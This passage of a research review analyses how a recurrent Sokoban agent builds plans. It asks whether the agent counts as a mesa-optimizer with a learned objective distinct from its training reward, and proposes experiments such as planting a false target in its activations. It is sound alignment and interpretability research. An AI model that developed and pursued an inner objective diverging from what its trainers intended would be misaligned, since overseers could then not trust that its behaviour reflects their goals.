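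The agent also has to update its plan as it moves. After each move, the new picture shows the agent, and perhaps a box, in a different place. The input kernels then add values of the opposite sign to the step the agent has just taken, which deletes that step from the plan.

The network builds a path for each box separately, and the paths are connected only in that they are marked on the same grid. It doesn't seem to compute what the whole board will look like after a series of pushes. A normal search program would move one box on its simulated board, then plan for the next box from the new position.

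In a level from the earlier paper, the agent fails in a way that fits this description. It keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, whereas a program that simulated the whole board would find the target already occupied. But the team hasn't traced this failure to the separate paths, and in other levels the agent does reassign one of two boxes heading for the same target.

The 2026 abstract describes the kernels only as "part of a learned transition model". The kernels capture how one object moves, which is enough to propose possible paths. The network must handle conflicts between boxes in some other way, which the published account explains much less well.

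### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most obvious gap in this explanation. The paper's list of channels describes them as not very useful, but according to its main text, they sometimes matter and seem to play a larger role on difficult levels. The team is confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, but they could still determine which path the agent takes on difficult levels.

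Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, switching to another and then returning to the first, but nobody has found what triggers the switch. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Slight changes, such as moving the agent one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, can make the network produce a different plan for no apparent reason.

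The clear pattern of straight extension comes from averaging many kernels. Most of the individual kernels that connect box-down channels to each other don't show it. An average can be the right summary if the kernels' effects add up, and the backtracking and winner-takes-all edits suggest that this one captures something real. But it doesn't explain what the irregular parts of each kernel do.

### Larger boards

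If the network builds paths by repeating a local rule, that rule should also work on boards larger than the 10 by 10 ones the network trained on. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but the final block can't because it has separate weights for every square.

In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the final block, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a probe that has 135. The probe estimates the next action at every square from the last recurrent layer, then pools these estimates over the board. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, it predicts the original block's action 77.9% of the time.

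They tested this version on collections of levels made for human players, many of which have more than four boxes.

| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The largest level the network solved measured 14 by 27 squares, nearly four times the area of the training boards. It had no further training, so the rules it uses to build plans aren't tied to one board size. The lower success rates on large boards are harder to interpret, because large levels are often more difficult puzzles and the probe sometimes picks a different move from the one the original block would have chosen.

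Specially built levels isolate the effect of size. In one kind, the player pushes boxes through a series of long parallel lanes, a simple task that requires a long path. The network solves these levels up to 15 by 15 but fails on larger ones, however many thinking steps it gets. It solves the backtracking level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

Marks in the path channels become weaker as a path grows, and the path fades out after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 85% of a mark's strength, for example, about 9% would be left after 15 squares and less than 1% after 30. This hardly mattered on the training boards, because boxes and targets were never far apart.

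Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the recurrent layers' activations, which include the extension kernels, by 1.2. In the example, each extension would then keep 0.85 × 1.2 = 102% of the mark's strength, so the path would no longer fade. With this one change, the network solved the lane levels up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 by 40, which is 16 times the area of the training boards.

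A factor of 1.4 was too large for the 40 by 40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop without backtracking, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. This makes sense if erasing a path depends on a balance between positive and negative values, which a larger factor can upset.

The successful repair is strong evidence for the explanation, because the team could see why the network failed and used that to choose which weights to change. The team demonstrated the repair only on levels of these two designs, though, and didn't report how the stronger kernels perform on the collections made for human players. Multiplying all the network's weights, or just the kernels of the path channels, didn't work as well. If only the path channels carried a plan across the board, strengthening their kernels should have been enough, so other channels probably help to maintain long paths.

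## Does the Sokoban agent have an objective of its own?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the agent's path-building that it is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for good options. The evidence that it searches is fairly good, if "search" includes rough comparisons between unfinished plans. The evidence that it represents an objective separately is weaker, and no published study seems to have tried the most direct test, planting a false target inside the network.

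### The definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that earn more reward. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta").

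Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of objective:

- The base objective is the criterion used in training, which for the Sokoban agent is the reward.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion that the network itself uses to select between outputs. Only an optimizer has one.
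- The behavioural objective is what the system appears to pursue, judging from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, if only the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that training will favour mesa-optimizers when situations vary a lot and the network can store intermediate results. The Sokoban agent fits both conditions well, since it was trained on 900,000 levels and has a memory. But the paper also acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge any particular network. The dispute over the Sokoban agent is partly about what "search" and "explicitly" mean.

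### A research group changes its view

In July 2024, the research group FAR AI, where Taufeeque and his co-authors work, announced in a forum post that it had a clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer. The evidence was then behavioural, mainly that the agent solved more levels when given extra thinking time and paced when it wasn't. A reader objected that Hubinger's definition requires internal search, and that the extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would.

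The paper behind the post was *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024). The group later added the probes for box and agent directions and revised the paper more than once. An October 2024 version leaned towards the view that the network searches, but the 2025 version reports, with low confidence, that it does not search explicitly.

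One reason was that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could not find values for competing plans. They trained probes to predict the output of the value head, and a probe that read a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation. This is weak evidence that the agent evaluates plans, because a probe that saw only each channel's average over the board, which contains no information about where anything is, still explained 95.2% to 99.5%. They think the probes indirectly count the squares the agent is going to step on. That count nearly determines the value, because the agent solves almost every standard level and the value then depends mostly on how long it takes.

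Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network kept an estimate for each route, squares on a good route might give higher readings than squares on a bad one. The group looked for this pattern in pictures of the probes' output and didn't find it.

The other reason was that the number of thinking steps a level needs poorly matches the number of positions A* has to examine. This is weak evidence against search in general, because the group's A* program estimated the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to the nearest target, ignoring walls. Different levels would be difficult for a search with better estimates, and the first version of the paper suggested this explanation for the mismatch.

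### Path strength as a value

In their next paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights and reached the opposite conclusion. They list four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore, and a value function for choosing the final plan. They argue that the network has a counterpart to each, and that the activations in the path channels serve as the value function.

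In this account, positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along the paths, so a path's activation at the box reflects what lies further along it. Any other mechanism can influence which path the network selects by adding to or subtracting from a path's activation.

The Sokoban agent has a separate activation for every square on a path, whereas a conventional program would store one number for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's value as the equilibrium that these activations reach. Each of the agent's three layers also has its own version of the plan and its values.

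Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They dropped the words "search" and "value function" from the paper's final title, but they still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer in their conference slides. There they refer more cautiously to "sort of a value function" and define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and was itself produced by an optimizer, without requiring an explicitly represented objective.

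### Making the agent prefer the longer route

If path strength is a value, it differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues say the values in the path channels don't capture the length of a plan. The agent still usually takes short routes because they connect to the target first.

They tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations by hand, leaving each two squares short of the target. Both routes then grew to the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the shorter one won.

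A* ranks a partial route by the distance already covered plus the estimated distance remaining. The totals are 13 and 7 in both versions of the test, so A* would choose the shorter route each time. The network's choice depended on the remaining distance, and activation strength decided the tie. This is closer to greedy best-first search, a simpler algorithm that considers only the remaining distance. In normal play neither route is partly built at the start, so the shorter one has less distance remaining and the agent appears to choose by total length.

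The training reward favours the shorter route. Six extra moves add 0.6 in penalties. If we ignore the agent's walking, discounting also reduces a finishing bonus of 10 to about 8.1 after 7 moves and 6.7 after 13. In Hubinger's terms, short solutions are part of the agent's behavioural objective, but the mechanism that selects paths doesn't seem to include shortness in its criterion.

The experiment used only one level and a starting state that the network might never reach on its own. The team didn't report results for a mirrored version of the level, so a slight difference in the winner-takes-all weights between directions could have helped the longer route win the tie. The claim that the activations don't capture path length at all may also be too strong, because marks fade as a path grows, which gives a distant target less influence.

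Ordinary levels provide some indirect support. On 5.3% of the medium levels, the agent succeeds with or without six thinking steps but earns less reward with them. In one of the worse cases, it starts with a different box and has to walk back for the others. Extra thinking time usually helps, but a network that compared finished solutions by length should rarely replace a short one with a longer one.

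### Does this meet the definition?

#### Evaluating a plan

Nobody has found a place where the network scores a complete route. Directions compete on individual squares. The value probes didn't detect a whole-route score either, but they tested for predicted reward and could have missed a different criterion, such as path strength.

The network evaluates unfinished routes in a limited way. A wall can weaken a path all the way back to a fork, so the choice there depends on a consequence several squares away. But this mainly detects whether a route is blocked. If two routes both work, the network selects one by how soon and how strongly they connect, and there is no sign that it compares how good their results are. It also extends each box's path separately, so it doesn't seem to evaluate a plan for the whole board.

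#### Separating the objective from the planning

In a conventional search program, a programmer can change the goal without changing the search procedure. Part of the Sokoban network's objective is separable in this way, because the network takes the target positions from the input image and uses the same extension kernels to build paths to the targets wherever they are.

The rest follows from how the network builds plans. Boxes go to targets because the input kernels start paths there and other signals stop them there. The extension kernels produce the tendency towards short routes. The same activations hold the plan and its value, so a researcher can't easily raise the value of a route without adding more of that route to the plan.

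*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* makes a similar point about a simpler network from the same line of research. The network can find a path between any two points in a maze, so it is technically a learned optimizer. But its range of possible goals is so narrow that the paper describes it as of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Sokoban needs more complicated plans, but its goal also varies only in where the targets are.

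#### How strictly to read "explicitly represented"

The best argument for the mesa-optimizer claim is that Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as whatever criterion the network uses to select between outputs. Path strength is such a criterion. Researchers can read it from the activations, and changing it changes the network's choice. The definition doesn't require the network to store its objective separately from its plans, or the objective to match the training reward.

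The best objection to treating signal strength as an objective is that it makes the definition too easy to meet. Signals compete in almost every network, and the strongest usually wins. In the maze agent, for example, a pull towards the cheese competes with a pull towards the corner, so the agent would count as an optimizer too, without any evidence that it considers different routes. The Sokoban agent does differ in that the strength of a path depends on where the path leads, but this is better evidence that the network searches than that it represents an objective.

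On balance, the network carries out a limited form of search, which answers most of the objection to the 2024 post. It is a mesa-optimizer under the definition in the slides. It arguably meets the 2019 definition's requirement for search, but whether it has an explicit objective, which that definition also requires, depends on how strictly one reads the requirement.

The label is also a weaker guide to behaviour than it may seem. Hubinger and colleagues worried about networks that consistently pursue an unsafe objective. They assumed that search would give a network a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

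### How the network represents targets

The network marks the target squares. One channel in the third layer identifies them with an F1 score of 97.8%. Another channel is positive on unsolved boxes and targets (F1 92.8%) and negative on solved targets (F1 93.0%). These scores are unsurprising because the picture already shows the targets.

The team's informal notes on the channels give weak evidence that such marks affect play. They describe a channel in the second layer that combines information about targets, boxes and the agent's future positions. Removing this channel changed the agent's play on 18 of 20 levels, but the target marks may not be responsible for the change, since the channel also carries other information.

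The paths that grow backwards from targets are better evidence that the network treats targets as end points, because they would be of little use unless a box should finish there.

However, the network represents the end of one box's path this way, while the end state of the game is a board with every box on a target. In the level where the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, it places one and then pushes it off to make room for the other. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic failure of planning programs that pursue subgoals separately, so that reaching one undoes another. They say such cases are rare, but the cases suggest that the agent can pursue a target for each box without representing the finished board.

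#### Does the agent choose a target first?

To test whether the agent picks a target and then plans a route to it, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target would receive a box next. Its F1 score was 54.3%. Edits made with this probe had the intended effect 4.6% of the time on average, and 13.2% in the best case. All three figures are far below those for the box-direction probe.

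These results suggest that the network doesn't rely on a stored choice of target. The choice may follow from which path connects first and outcompetes the others. But the edits may also have failed because they left the old path in place. If the path channels still lead a box to one target, changing the label on another may do little. Elsewhere in this network, editing channels directly worked better than using probes, so a more precise edit might also work better here.

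### Planting a false target

In the maze agent, researchers wrote a false cheese position into the network, and the mouse often went there. The matching experiment in Sokoban would be to write a false target into the network at an empty floor square and check whether the agent pushes a box there. The edits to path channels don't test this, because they write in the route or the next move. Bush and colleagues' detours don't test it either, because they sent boxes to the usual targets by a longer route.

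The experiment is harder in the Sokoban agent than in the maze agent. In the maze agent, everything that reaches the later layers passes through the edited layer. The Sokoban network sends the encoded picture into all three recurrent layers at every tick, so those layers would keep receiving input that conflicts with the false target. Editing the encoded picture would avoid this problem, but that is nearly the same as drawing a target on the board, and the agent already responds to visible targets, since it solves 99.3% of unseen standard levels. The edit therefore has to come later, in the channels that mark targets.

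One way to run it would be as follows:

1. Choose a floor square that a box can reach but where it wouldn't normally stop, preferably around a corner.
2. Run the network on a copy of the level with a real target on that square, and save the activations of the target-marking channels there.
3. Run the original level and copy in the saved activations at every tick. On one real target, replace the same channels' activations with those from a run in which that square is plain floor.
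4. Check whether a path grows back from the false target, and whether the agent pushes a box there and leaves it.

As a control, the researchers would write activations of similar size into channels that don't mark targets. They could also add a wall on the route. If the agent then pushed the box around the wall to the false target, this would show that the planning process uses the edited target, and that the edit isn't just pulling the box in one direction.

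If a path grew but the agent pushed the box past the square, the marks would help start paths, but the signals for stopping would come from elsewhere. If the edit had no effect, the network might be rereading the target locations from the image. In that case, the agent would still be aiming for the targets, but the channels that mark them would not be the representation that guides its choices. The edit would probably have some effect, though, because these channels supply part of the signal that stops a path at a target.

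### The four tests applied to the Sokoban agent

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the end state be read from the activations? | Yes for the target squares and which of them are solved. A representation of the finished board is not shown |
| Does editing it redirect the agent to the edited end? | Not tested with a false target. Edits to the next-target probe rarely work, while edits to the route often do |
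| Does the network compute and compare consequences? | Partly. It works out where pushes lead and drops blocked paths, but nobody has found a score for a finished plan |
| Does it settle the choice when tendencies disagree? | Often in the corridor levels, if the agent has time for the path from the far target to reach the entrance |

Of the three agents, the Sokoban agent comes closest to passing the third test, but whether it passes the second is still unresolved. It therefore doesn't yet count as having an outcome target, although the backward paths from the target squares make it a strong candidate. If it does have one, the target is most likely a set of squares where boxes should finish, with no separate objective for scoring whole solutions.

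## Do other trained networks show the same?

Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same task can reach similar scores by different means. Most detailed findings on planning come from only one or two trained networks per game. In Sokoban, researchers have also read plans from several networks of other designs, including some without memory, but report editing those plans in only three. The evidence from other games is thinner, and most of it comes from networks whose activations are laid out like the board.

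### Four more runs of the same design

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. They had labelled the first network's channels by eye, but for these they used an automatic rule. The rule selects a channel if its activations predict a box's or the agent's moves in some direction with an AUC above 0.95, allowing for channels that are offset or negative. A channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps away better than the next move.

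| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term channels among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 |
| Second run | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Third run | 28 | 8 | 5 |
| Fourth run | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Fifth run | 27 | 6 | 5 |

The rule only roughly matches the hand labels for box and agent channels on the original network, with an F1 score of 73.7%. It finds 31 box channels where the team had labelled 20, probably because some channels that combine several directions also predict one of them well. The counts are more useful for comparing the networks than for estimating how many channels of each kind a network has. All five networks have both short-term and long-term channels.

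The averaged extension kernels also look alike, carrying marks forwards and backwards along the direction of a push in each new network. The competition between directions is less uniform. The team reports that most of the networks have the expected pattern, in which each direction strengthens itself and has "negative or weaker" connections to the others. A weaker connection would suppress another direction only if it was also negative, so this part of the mechanism may vary between runs.

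These checks cover what the channels predict and how the weights look. The causal evidence for what the channels do, from edits and memory erasure, comes only from the original network. It would be surprising if channels and kernels this similar didn't play a similar role.

In chess, both forgotten puzzles and, in one example, the flow of information back from a future move's square recur in other Leela networks.

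### Sokoban networks of other designs

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), with one layer that runs nine times per move, and a DRC(9,1), with nine layers that each run once. Both apply nine layers of computation per move, as the DRC(3,3) does. They trained for 100 million moves instead of 250 million, so their lower scores may partly reflect shorter training.

The DRC(1,9) solves 84.9% of unseen standard levels. Five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels, although the plan decoded from it becomes more accurate during those steps. When the team repeated the detour experiments, edits very often sent the agent along the longer route. They sent a box the long way somewhat less often, but still much more often than random vectors did.

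The DRC(9,1) solves 94.2% of the standard levels and gains 5.3% on the medium levels when given thinking steps. It is an ordinary recurrent network with no extra runs between moves, so a plan can form without them. Probes decode the box plan well only in layers 6 to 8, and the agent's path well only in layers 8 and 9.

Editing this network took vectors four times as strong. Edits to the box plan worked far better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. The team suggests that several layers hold the box plan but only layer 6 can change it.

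Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a smaller network, the DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. The probe for box directions is clearly less accurate on this network than on the DRC(3,3), with an F1 score that the paper reports as 72.3% in one place and 60% in another. It predicts the next few pushes well but distant ones less well. The plan grows and improves with thinking steps. The agent also paces in loops early in levels, and thinking steps remove about 60% of these loops, compared with 75% for the DRC(3,3).

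With more thinking steps, the DRC(3,3) solves levels that have longer solutions, but this finding did not carry over to the DRC(1,1). The additional levels that the DRC(1,1) solves do not have longer solutions on average. The extra steps seem to help it avoid greedy mistakes without extending how far ahead it can plan.

#### Networks without a memory

A residual network, or ResNet, passes the board through a fixed series of blocks once per move and keeps nothing for the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks. A probe on all nine blocks together reached an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels, and it predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The best probe on a single layer reached only 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

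This probe reads 1,024 numbers per square, while the DRC(3,3) probe reads 192, and the team tested the two probes on levels of different difficulty. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two networks plan equally well. The ResNet solves 59.4% of the medium levels, and the DRC(3,3) 76.6%.

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks. Probes for box pushes improve until about the tenth block and then get worse, while probes for the agent's own path peak at about the sixteenth. The network seems to determine where the boxes will go before it determines where the agent has to walk. In one of the four levels the team drew, the early layers send two boxes to the same target, and later layers send one of them to a target further away. But the network had a working plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels.

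The detour edits worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than at later blocks. The team suggests that the network drafts its plan there and then refines it. The "never" labels might instead act like a wall across the short route because the first block is so close to the input. Edits that leave the short route alone, like those the team tried on the DRC(3,3), would help separate the two explanations.

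The table shows which findings survived in each network.

| Network | Can a probe read the plan? | Does the plan improve with more computation? | Do edits redirect the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Yes, mostly the near future | Yes, over thinking steps | Not reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes, over thinking steps | Yes, less often for boxes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, in the later layers | Yes, over thinking steps | Yes, depending on the layer |
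| ResNet, 9 blocks | Yes, from all blocks together | Only from block to block | Not reported |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Yes | Only from block to block | Yes, especially at the first block |

A ResNet can't gain time by pacing, because it starts its computation over at every move. Its mechanism also can't be quite the same as the DRC(3,3)'s, which lengthens paths by applying the same kernels repeatedly. Each ResNet block has its own weights, so training would have to produce suitable kernels in many blocks separately. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed kernels only in DRC networks, and they caution that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

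### A plan for the next sixteen moves

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game on a 13 by 13 board. The agent earns 1 point for each piece of food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for eating a ghost. It can eat ghosts only in the 20 turns after taking a pill. At other times the ghosts chase the agent, and the episode ends if they catch it.

The team first looked for the concept that had worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, however many moves away that is. They found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 moves. Small probes could detect whether the agent would visit a square, but predicting the direction well also required information from neighbouring squares. The network may represent only which squares the agent will visit,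 or it may spread the information about direction across several squares.

The shorter horizon makes sense because moving ghosts can quickly make a long route useless. But the team chose the 16-move version after others had failed, which makes the result less convincing than if they had fixed the prediction in advance. They call the result very preliminary, and they did not edit the network, so the evidence covers only what a probe can predict.

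In the examples the team drew, the decoded paths often lead to a pill, or to a ghost when the agent can eat ghosts. The team suspects that the agent plans up to such a target, however many moves away it is, and that a fixed limit of 16 moves only approximates this. Among these further networks, this one comes closest to showing an end state. Researchers could test this by marking a different pill as the end of the path and seeing whether the agent goes there.

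Some work on mazes and navigation instead examines how networks represent the layout of the world. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues that found representations of the maze in maze-solving transformers, and one by Wijmans and colleagues that found maps in the memories of blind navigation agents. They point out that such studies identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm that uses it. An agent could use a map to plan, or just to avoid walls while following a simple rule.

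### AI researchers investigate the Sokoban agent

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI systems could discover the Sokoban findings on their own. They used Station, an environment in which six language-model agents choose research questions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how the plans guide behavior. The agents had no access to the web or to the results of Bush and colleagues.

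Before the runs, Du and Chung divided those results into 11 criteria:

- Four concern probing, such as whether the network's activations predict movements several steps ahead.
- Four concern how plans form, including revision and building from both ends.
- Three concern edits, including whether the AI researchers steered the agent from a short route to a long one.

Over three runs, the AI researchers recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They did best on probing. They missed the finding that the network builds paths both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because they early on chose unsuitable things to probe for.

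A language model graded the reports. To check its grades, a researcher who co-wrote the original Sokoban paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgements.

Some of the language models that the AI researchers ran on came out a year after the original paper, so their training data may have included it. But recall probably explains little of the result. The other two systems ran on some or all of the same models and did far worse, and the AI researchers missed a finding stated in the paper's abstract.

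The result gives some support to the original analysis, because the AI researchers reached many of its conclusions without having been given them. It doesn't show that another network plans, since they studied a network they had been given. The criteria also reward agreement with the earlier paper, and Stephen Chung is an author of both.

Du and Chung's main text describes no new discovery about the Sokoban agent. They asked an author of the original paper to rate 24 research proposals that went beyond its findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on details that would reveal little about planning. This author might have marked down an unexpected finding for falling outside the original paper's focus, but none of the proposals is reported to have led to one.

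### How the grid helps

All the Sokoban networks above keep their activations in a grid shaped like the board, which makes plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues' smallest probe needs only 160 weights because it reads one square at a time, using the same weights for every square.

If a network instead stored the same plan with no spatial order, a linear probe would need all 2,048 numbers in a layer to label any one square. With separate weights for each of the five labels on each of the 64 squares, the probe would have 2,048 × 5 × 64 = 655,360 weights. A probe that large needs far more data and is more likely to learn to solve the puzzle itself. Its failure would be weak evidence that the network had no plan.

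Bush and colleagues expect their square-by-square method to suit convolutional networks that play Atari games, but not the fully connected networks that often control simulated robots. Leela's layout has a similar advantage. Sandmann and colleagues explain that its output draws on all 64 squares, so a reading from a middle layer includes every activation that contributes to the move. In a typical language model, the same method reads from only one position in the text.

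The grid may also make plans easier to learn, since one convolutional kernel can represent a push to the right anywhere on the board. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the DRC particularly well suited to planning in grid worlds.

Leela is partial evidence that look-ahead doesn't depend on convolution, since attention can connect any two squares directly. But Leela still receives the board and scores its moves square by square. A stronger test would be to train a Sokoban agent whose network receives the board as one long list and has no internal grid. If that agent also solved more levels when given extra thinking time, researchers would have reason to look for a plan in some other format.

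### Seeing the whole board

The maze agent, Leela and the Sokoban agent all receive the full current state of the board or maze at every move. The cheese's place in the picture therefore always corresponds to its place in the maze. When researchers write a false cheese position into the maze network, they usually can't tell whether they have changed a target in the maze or only a location in the picture that attracts the mouse.

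Small mazes are an exception, because their corners lie nearer the middle of the picture. Turner used this difference when he transferred the top-right vector from a tiny maze to a larger one, and the result suggested that the vector represents a place in the picture.

The difference matters once the target disappears from the picture, because an agent with a target in the world should still be able to head for it. The maze agent has no memory and can't do this, but the Sokoban agent does have one. Researchers could test it by letting it form a plan and then showing it a target square as plain floor.

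If a target were removed and the agent still pushed a box to where the target had been, it might only be completing a stored route. Blocking that route with a wall would test this, because only an agent that remembered the target could build a new path to it. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because targets never disappear in training and the agent has had no reason to remember them.

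Training an agent that sees only a few squares around itself would avoid this problem, since it would often have to remember a target it had seen earlier. A fixed place in the world would move across the agent's view as it walked, so researchers could write a false target into the network once and let the agent take several steps. If the network represented the target as a place in the world, the agent would go to one particular square and stop. If it represented the target as a position in the agent's view, the false target would stay the same distance ahead and the agent would never reach it.
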